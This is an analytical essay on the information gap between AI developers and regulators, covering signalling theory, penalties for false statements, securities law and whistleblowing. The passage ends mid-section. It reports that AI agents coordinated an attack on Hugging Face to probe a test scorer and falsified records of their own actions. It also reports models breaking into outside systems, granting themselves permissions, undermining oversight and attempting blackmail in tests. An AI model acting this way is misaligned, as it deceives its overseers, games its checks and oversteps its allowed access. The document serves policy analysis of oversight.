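# Information asymmetry between AI developers and regulators over alignment evidence

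## What does a developer know about its model that a regulator does not?

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one side of a dealing knows something that matters to the other side, which can't easily check it. The seller of a used car, for example, usually knows more about its faults than the buyer does. A company that builds large AI models has the same kind of advantage over any public body that must judge whether a model is safe to release. Its staff trained and tested the model, often for months before anyone else could use it, and formed a view of how it behaves. The regulator has only what the company sends and what anyone can learn by using the finished product.

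A model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developer and its users intend, including when nobody is watching it. That last condition causes most of the regulator's difficulty, because a model that behaves well only under test can pass the same tests as one that behaves well everywhere. Evidence about whether a model is aligned therefore has to include much more than test results. The developer holds most of this evidence, which includes training records, logs of what the model did while staff used it for ordinary work, and incident reports.

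### What stays inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to open some of those files to four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the list, which is a fair inventory of them. It covers saved copies of models and the code behind them, the data used to train and test them, OpenAI's monitoring tools and internal technical papers, and conversations with the staff who did the work. An outsider without such an agreement mostly lacks access to this material.

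The training records are perhaps the most informative, because they show which behaviour the developer rewarded. A model learns partly by trying things and being scored, and if cheating earns a good score, it will tend to cheat more. When OpenAI's staff reviewed one training run in the summer of 2026, they found agents increasingly probing and exploiting parts of their environment when the proper tools failed, and sometimes being rewarded for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone with access only to the finished model might notice the habit, but would struggle to learn where it came from, or whether later training had removed it or only made it rarer during tests.

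A developer also knows about the models it never releases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic conducts its research. It described three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, and another left over from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR refers to them by names such as "Model 3" and understands that Anthropic's own codenames are different, which shows how much is kept from outsiders. Abandoned models are also evidence, because if a developer trained several versions and kept the one that passed its tests, the pass means less than it appears to.

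Logs of internal use matter for a different reason, because they record what a model did when given real work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the plans of one of the four organisations to which OpenAI gave inside access. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI on four questions: whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. An outsider with an ordinary account could start on the second question. The other three require the developer's files, or are at least much easier to answer with them.

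Some of what a developer knows is in no formal record, only in what its researchers tell each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

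Developers have good reasons for much of this secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in METR's study in the same way, saying that publishing exactly what speeds up the company's research would give others a roadmap. In remarks reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A regulator cannot rely on these reasons alone, because a company with something to hide would give the same ones.

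### One attack, seen from outside and from inside

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. From a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved, and concluded that the intruder was a swarm of AI agents, programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal on its own. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download and run.

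Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. They had been taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI has since said that most of the damage was done by a research model it kept for internal use only. A regulator who had carefully tested every OpenAI product on the market would have learned nothing directly about that model.

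OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents then joined the attack, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

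METR also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Press accounts had described an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. They lacked a way to make the scorer accept answers obtained by cheating. Many agents had also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all of them small trials as far as METR could see.

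These findings would change what a sensible regulator did next. Hugging Face's log is consistent with a criminal misusing somebody's model, which calls for tighter control of customers. OpenAI's first admission is consistent with a leaky test environment. A large group of agents cooperating to deceive whoever is checking their work, and tampering with the evidence, points to an alignment problem, which better security alone will not fix. The same 17,000 events are compatible with all three explanations, and the agents' written reasoning, which distinguishes between them, was on OpenAI's computers.

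METR's head counts look reliable. It took a random sample of 100 messages, traced them to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Its conclusion about motive deserves a little more caution, because the transcripts were too many and too long for people to read in six days, and the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

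The larger limit is the investigation's scope, because METR's agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the investigation had covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". The behaviour's origins in training probably matter most to a regulator wondering about the next model, and that information stayed inside OpenAI.

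OpenAI did not know at first either. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Its staff did not find evidence that the intruder was OpenAI until 20 July, although the company had held the records all along. A developer's advantage over the regulator is thus partly knowledge and partly custody of files that it can read but may not have read, so a developer can sincerely say that its model is safe and be mistaken.

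Outsiders also cannot easily tell how unusual the July attack was. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not know for sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

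Subramanyam was still calling for a duty to report two years after *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers regularly pass safety-critical information about their most advanced models to people in government, industry and civil society. The paper's reasoning was close to the argument here: developers hold the information, and policymakers cannot design good rules without it.

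### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists describe this kind of relationship in terms of a principal and an agent. The principal relies on somebody else; the agent is the better-informed party on whom the principal relies. Here the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. (The word is unfortunate, given the AI agents of the previous pages. Those are software, and "AI agent" will always mean the software.)

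The principal may be unable to observe two things, the agent's private information and its conduct. Economists call the information an agent already holds its type. A developer's type is what it privately knows or believes about how likely its model is to cause a serious incident. Adverse selection is the harm that results when the principal cannot tell good types from bad and has to treat them alike. If nobody can observe a developer's precautions, or if somebody else bears the loss when they fail, the developer has less reason to take them. The resulting loss of care is called moral hazard.

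The Hugging Face case involved both hidden information (what OpenAI's training records showed about its research model) and hidden action (how closely its staff watched the tests). On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to AI agents using the message board and decided that the test could go on. Axios reported that decision in late August, when OpenAI published its own account. No regulator could have rewarded or punished the decision at the time.

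Moral hazard and adverse selection call for different remedies. If the developer bears the consequences when things go wrong, it has a reason to take care even when unobserved, which addresses moral hazard. Addressing adverse selection means getting the developer to reveal what it already knows. In practice the two problems overlap, because a developer that expects nobody to ask what its logs contain has little reason to read them.

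*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, is the standard account of what hidden information can do to a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Sellers of used cars know which ones are lemons but buyers don't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car, so it is too low for owners of the best cars, who keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

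Akerlof gave a numerical example in which the whole market disappears. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x* dollars, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so with full information every car would be sold. If buyers cannot see the quality and the price is *p*, somewhere between 0 and 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would still be worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no one buys at any price.

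A regulator of AI models is in a slightly different position from Akerlof's buyers. In the simplest case, it can only approve or refuse a model, not offer a lower price when the quality is uncertain. Developers of good models also don't withdraw as owners of good cars do, because approval is as valuable to them as ever. The harm is that the regulator gives the same answer to applicants it can't tell apart, and that answer is wrong for some of them.

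### Knowing more, or only hoping more

A developer can be more confident than a regulator without having seen more evidence, contrary to the assumption so far. Two people can read the same file and reach different estimates because one of them is more hopeful by temperament, has spent three years on the project, or has money in it. In that case, the developer has a different opinion but no private information in the relevant sense.

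In principle, one could tell whether a gap comes from information or opinion by letting the regulator read everything the developer has read. If the regulator's estimate then moves to the developer's, the gap was one of information, and if they still disagree, it is one of opinion. METR's study of Anthropic looks like an information gap closing, though it concerned the speed of the company's progress and not alignment. After METR had seen the internal data, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. The alarm of 27 June looks more like a matter of judgement, because the staff on call saw what was happening and thought it tolerable, while a more anxious colleague might have seen the same alert and stopped the test.

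Even if a regulator could establish beyond doubt that a developer was confident, it would learn something about the model only if that confidence came from evidence. If the confidence came from optimism, the regulator would learn something about the developer but remain as uncertain about the model as before. Real estimates will nearly always combine evidence and optimism. No developer has watched a thousand comparable releases and counted one disaster, so a figure like "one in a thousand" has to involve a good deal of judgement, however many logs the developer has collected.

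### Two invented developers

This example uses invented figures to compare remedies, because nobody has real ones. Two developers each ask a regulator for permission to release a model. Release is worth $20 billion to each developer, and a serious incident would cost other people $500 billion. Based on private evidence about its own model, the confident developer estimates a 0.1% chance of such an incident, and the doubtful developer estimates 10%. The example assumes for now that both estimates are right.

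| | Confident developer | Doubtful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of release to the developer | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of a serious incident | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected cost to others | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Net result for society | gain of $19.5 billion | loss of $30 billion |

A regulator who could see the bottom row would approve the confident developer and refuse the doubtful one, but to this regulator the two applications look the same. If it thinks either kind of developer equally likely, approving an application brings society an expected 0.5 × $19.5 billion − 0.5 × $30 billion, a loss of $5.25 billion, so it refuses both. It would reach the same decision by comparing chances of an incident, because the average across the two developers is 5.05%, above the 4% ($20 billion divided by $500 billion) at which release breaks even.

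Refusing every applicant is the right decision given what the regulator knows. With full information, the regulator would have approved only the half of applicants worth approving, for an average gain of $9.75 billion per application. It loses all of that gain because it can't tell which applicants are worth approving.

A regulator with a better opinion of the industry makes the opposite mistake and approves doubtful models. Let *q* be the share of applicants it believes to be of the confident kind. Approving everyone carries no expected net loss when 19.5*q* − 30(1 − *q*) is at least zero, which requires *q* to be at least about 60.6%. The regulator approves both kinds of developer at or above that threshold and blocks both below it. At 70%, society gains an expected $4.65 billion per application, compared with $13.65 billion under full information. The $9 billion difference is the expected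 loss from the doubtful models that the regulator approves.

The example counts no benefit to users beyond what the developer earns, and it allows only one size of incident and two kinds of developer. The result also depends on the harm being very large. If an incident cost $200 billion instead of $500 billion, the doubtful developer's release would just break even, and the regulator could approve both kinds without expecting a loss. The example also deliberately leaves out liability. Neither developer pays any part of the $500 billion, so the doubtful one wants approval exactly as much as the confident one does.

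## Can a regulator take the developer's word, and do penalties for lying help?

The easiest way to find out what a developer believes is to ask it. Suppose the regulator asks both invented developers whether their models are aligned. The confident developer truthfully says yes. The doubtful developer also says yes, because it might then get permission to release its model, which it would certainly be refused if it said no. Since both give the same answer, the regulator has no reason to change its mind and still refuses them both.

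Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk because it is as easy to make when false as when true, and the listener can't check it. This hurts the confident developer, which has told the truth but can't make its answer sound different from its rival's.

All this assumes that a doubtful developer will lie, but some won't. Let *h* be the share of doubtful developers that would admit their doubts whatever they stood to lose. If confident and doubtful developers are equally common, confident ones make up 1/(2 − *h*) of the applicants still claiming alignment. That fraction reaches the regulator's 60.6% threshold for approving everyone when *h* is about 35%, so a moderately honest industry would be enough. But the regulator has no good way to measure *h*, and once it starts approving developers on their word, lying is worth $20 billion to any firm that was honest only because lying had never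 paid.

### How much can talk convey?

In the example, the doubtful developer wants approval whatever the truth about its model. The interests of real developers and regulators may be less opposed. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested party can convey by talk alone when its goals are close to the listener's.

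Their best-known case, called uniform-quadratic, fits a regulator fairly well. A model's safety, *s*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows its value. The regulator decides how much freedom to allow, from 0 (the model stays in the laboratory) to 1 (anyone may use it for anything). The regulator wants to allow exactly *s*, while the developer wants a little more, *s* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom allowed and the freedom it wanted.

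The regulator can't rely on exact reports in this setting. If it took numbers at face value, a developer with *s* = 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then add 0.2, and soon the regulator could infer nothing about *s* from the reports.

The regulator can still trust a coarser report. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can usefully choose between two messages, "keep it restricted" when *s* is below 0.3 and "it is safe" when *s* is above. The regulator responds to each message with the middle of its range, allowing 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers to admit the problem rather than lie and get more freedom than it wants. The boundary falls at 0.3 because a developer there wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, and so doesn't mind which message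 it sends.

In general, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. For *N* messages, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1 for the ranges to fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.05 therefore allows at most three distinguishable messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more, only one message is left, so talk conveys nothing. The regulator may learn nothing even when the bias is small, because there is always another stable outcome in which the regulator ignores the developer and the developer, knowing this, says whatever it likes.

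People seem to be somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than they should have if they cared only about the payoff, while receivers sometimes trusted biased messages too much and sometimes discounted them too heavily. Relying on this honesty from AI developers would be risky, because laboratory volunteers usually give up only a few dollars by being honest and don't have lawyers editing their messages.

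The developer's bias shrinks if it expects to suffer from its own model's misbehaviour. Developers suffer some of the harm even without regulation. For example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. Liability for harm would increase the developer's share. But if a developer bears only a small part of a $500 billion loss, its bias is probably too large for its word to be of much use to a regulator.

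The width of each range also determines how much a regulator learns from a message. With a bias of 0.05, the boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The most worrying message, which a developer would rather not send, narrows the regulator's estimate of the model's safety to a range 0.13 wide, while the most reassuring message leaves a range of 0.53.

### An admission from Anthropic

Anthropic made a statement of that kind in August 2026. It publishes its own rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models will lead to serious harm. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, and changed this to "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a later report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated a "very low" rating for the more capable Claude Fable 5 and reported no new cause for concern in Opus 5. The full verdict,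 which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, added that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

Three weeks later the company raised its general rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, also listed the rating as "low".

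This admission seemed to go against Anthropic's interest, since it came ten weeks before the company filed to sell shares to the public. It deserves some credit for that, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Anthropic had already announced at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and after that few people would have believed another "very low" rating. The new rating also didn't stop the company from releasing Opus 5.5. And Anthropic presents itself to customers and investors as the careful developer, so a measured admission may help it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic volunteered so much alarming detail, on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst.

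A more basic weakness is that Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the ratings. The confident developer's 0.1% and the doubtful developer's 10% could both be called "low". A regulator can learn from the change that Anthropic has become more worried, but not how worried it is.

A regulator also can't assume that the evidence supports the developer's claim. METR reviewed another "very low" risk rating, this one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for the danger that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating and criticised the rigour of the argument. That doesn't mean the rating was wrong, or that Anthropic didn't believe it.

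### Promises a developer can withdraw

A developer's promise, such as "We will stop if we cannot make the next model safe", is also cheap talk if the company can withdraw it before it comes due. The promise sounds stronger than "our model is safe" because outsiders can eventually see whether the company stopped.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. It would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments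 made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

That argument may well be right about what is best for the world, but the original pledge still has little value as evidence. Competition was already a known problem in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. A regulator who relied on the pledge would have been depending on Anthropic not to change its mind.

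In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had not met that commitment as originally written, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, though Obsolete found those definitions less specific than the company had promised.

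The absence of a pledge isn't conclusive either. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed the training of a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

California now gives such promises some legal force. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can withdraw a promise without being fined. The risk of a fine also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less in the first place.

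### What a lie would have to cost

A penalty for false statements gives the developer a reason not to lie. Suppose a lie brings the developer a gain *V*, the regulator detects it with probability *p*, and the penalty for a detected lie is *F*. The expected penalty is *pF*, so the penalty deters lying only if *F* is greater than *V*/*p*.

For the doubtful developer, *V* is $20 billion. The penalty has to exceed $200 billion if the regulator catches one lie in ten, or about $22 billion if it catches nine in ten. These figures assume that a developer caught lying keeps its profit from the release. If it loses that profit, the required penalties fall to $180 billion and about $2.2 billion.

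A 10% chance of an incident is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If nobody examines the developer's files until an incident occurs, the doubtful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding scrutiny. Even after an incident, investigators must show what the company believed when it made its claims.

The maximum penalties in current laws are far smaller. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also penalizes false statements. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for deliberately or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

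| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of the $22 billion needed when the regulator catches nine lies in ten |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | about 1/22,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | about 1/7,400 at most |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | about 1/160 for Anthropic, on its 2025 revenue |

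The European limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing company it matters a lot which year is used. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Three per cent of the smaller figure is $138 million, and of the larger just over $1 billion. Even if detection were certain, the larger amount would not deter the doubtful developer, because the lie is worth $20 billion.

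A developer could break these rules more than once, and a prosecutor might count each false document separately, but under SB 53 it would take more than 20,000 violations for the fines to match the value of the lie. Lying also carries risks besides fines. A developer publicly found to have lied about safety could lose customers and staff, and under US law individuals can face up to five years in prison for knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency. An executive may care more about prison than about any fine on the company, although that penalty applies only when a federal agency is involved.

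SB 53 also has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, a company that honestly misjudged its model would face the same penalty as one that lied, and sensible companies would tell the public only what they were forced to. The exception requires the attorney general to show that the developer did not believe its statement or had no reasonable basis for it, which is hard when the statement is "the risk is low". A stated probability would be easier to test, but the law gives developers no reason to volunteer one.

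### When the listener is an investor

A developer that sells shares to the public faces much greater financial liability for false statements. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before the sale, contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

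The law limits damages to the offering price, so buyers of the 980 million shares could recover at most that same $81 billion. That would be more than enough to deter the doubtful developer if investors detected nine lies in ten, but not if they detected one in ten. In practice buyers would recover less, because damages depend on how far the share price has fallen, and the company can subtract any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. Buyers must also sue within three years of the offering, so they could not use this law if a flaw in a model's training first caused serious trouble in 2030.

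Investors can claim only for their own losses. The people who suffer the $500 billion of harm get nothing under section 11 unless they own the shares. The remedy also depends on the developer choosing to sell shares, which OpenAI does not plan to do until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

"Our model is aligned" is also closer to an opinion than to a fact an accountant can check. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered opinions in registration statements. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought shares argued that the stated belief was false.

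The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still make a company liable if the company doesn't hold it, or if the sentence contains a false fact. It can also mislead by omission. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" assumes that the company has a suitable basis for the belief, and may have been misled if the company never consulted a lawyer or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. But the company need not disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, one junior lawyer's doubts would not matter if six senior colleagues had approved the practice.

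These distinctions suit alignment well. Suppose a company writes that it believes its model is aligned. If its staff read the relevant logs and weighed them honestly, the company is probably safe from suit even if the model later causes a disaster. If its executives privately expected trouble, the company is liable. If they were sincerely optimistic but nobody had read the logs, investors have a good argument that the company misled them about the basis of its opinion. *Omnicare* thus distinguishes beliefs based on evidence from those based on hope, and the regulator cares about that distinction too.

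The decision is harder for investors to use. The Court required them to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry that the company had left out, and said that this would be no small task. Investors have no better access to those facts than the regulator does. A court can order a company to hand over its files, but usually only after the investors have found enough facts elsewhere to avoid dismissal.

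### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the best example so far of what a developer says under threat of penalties for lying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not vouch for the filing's accuracy, as noted on the cover. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks.

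Anthropic told investors that models, including its own, had already been involved in attempts to interfere with the systems that evaluate, grade or oversee them, and that AI systems assigned to assess other models had also misbehaved. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* also reports that the company admitted its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Anthropic also conceded that developers cannot fully control what a model does.

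The filing describes four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. A testing partner had left them connected to the internet by mistake, although their instructions said they had no internet access. One of them, an early version of a model, was working on a task that turned out to be impossible. It found a password and used it to become an administrator of somebody else's system, where it collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to escape oversight or coordinated with each other.

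*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft in which Anthropic wrote that a model's possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This may be the most useful admission for a regulator, because it affects how far any of Anthropic's ratings can be relied on.

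The press disagreed about whether another warning concerned the present or the future. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reported that, according to the filing, some models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported that Anthropic was describing advanced future systems and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Anthropic had published tests in 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, so the behaviour had already occurred, at least in staged situations.

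In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Facebook because the company's filings had said users' data might be misused when, the shareholders alleged, it already had been.

A regulator can probably conclude little from the length of the 93 pages of warnings alone. A company protects itself from lawsuits by listing everything that might go wrong, so a confident developer and a doubtful one would both file a long list. Wang and Soni note that SpaceX, a rocket company that also owns an AI developer, needed only about 38 pages, but it has less of a reputation for worrying. The specific incidents are more useful to a regulator, because others can check them and a company that invented or concealed them would run a real risk.

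Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and had treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, had publicly put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. The State of AI argued that describing the risk in its staff's terms would give Anthropic's opponents something to use against it, while playing the risk down would leave a senior employee on record contradicting the filing. Under *Omnicare*, one employee's dissent would not normally make a company's opinion misleading. It might count for more when the employee's job is to study the risk in question, though no court has had to decide that about AI.

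The filing also warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as the National Law Review points out.

### Employees who know

The penalty needed to deter lying depends so heavily on the chance of detection that raising the chance may be easier than raising the penalty. But a regulator without the developer's files has little hope of finding incidents that the developer itself struggles to find, as Anthropic did. According to Anthropic, a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three cases. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts to reach the total of four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one of the four occurred in January and Anthropic did not discover it until August, seven months later.

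A deliberate lie about those files is different, because somebody must know the truth and could report it. Suppose twenty employees know that a company's statement is false and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the penalty needed to deter the lie falls to about $23 billion. If each has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the regulator would learn of about 18% of such lies and the penalty must be about $110 billion. Real employees don't decide independently, since colleagues share loyalties and tend to wait for each other, so the actual chance of a report is probably lower than these figures.

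Companies can discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Two months later *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from going to regulators.

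SB 53 now protects some of these people in California. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. State law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, so SB 53 mainly adds protection for those who report dangerous activities that break no law.

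The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a troubling log would have to rely on the older, narrower law. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they extend to contractors and former staff. The Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports directly.

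None of these AI rules offers a reward to whistleblowers, who may lose their careers even if nobody formally retaliates. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and in 2023 it gave one person $279 million. An employee could already apply for an SEC award if they believed that a developer had lied to investors about its model, but not if they believed it had lied only to California's attorney general.

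Extending such rewards to AI safety law would achieve little while the fines remain so low. Thirty per cent of SB 53's maximum is $300,000, and a senior researcher at a company that investors value at $1.5 trillion may hold shares worth many times that. If legislators raised the penalty to the $22 billion needed in the example, even 10% would be $2.2 billion, enough to attract invented accusations and tempt a real witness to delay reporting while the case grew. A legislature could instead set a fixed reward unrelated to the fine, though it would have to guess how much is enough.

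Rewards might also damage the evidence. Researchers find problems partly by speculating to each other about what could be wrong with a model, and most of those worries come to nothing. If a colleague could cite any of them in a claim for a reward, people may stop writing them down. Companies would have another reason to limit who can see alarming results, which would leave fewer potential witnesses and fewer people able to notice a mistake.

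## What can a regulator learn from silence and from tests the developer chose?

Even when a regulator has little reason to believe a developer's claims, the developer may have evidence the regulator can check, such as a test report with the raw logs attached. The developer may also withhold that evidence. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue that someone with such evidence should gain nothing by withholding it, because a sensible listener will assume the worst.

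### How silence unravels

Suppose again that a model's safety, *s*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the regulator allows each model as much freedom as it thinks safe. This time every developer wants as much freedom for its model as it can get, and can either prove the model's value of *s* or say nothing.

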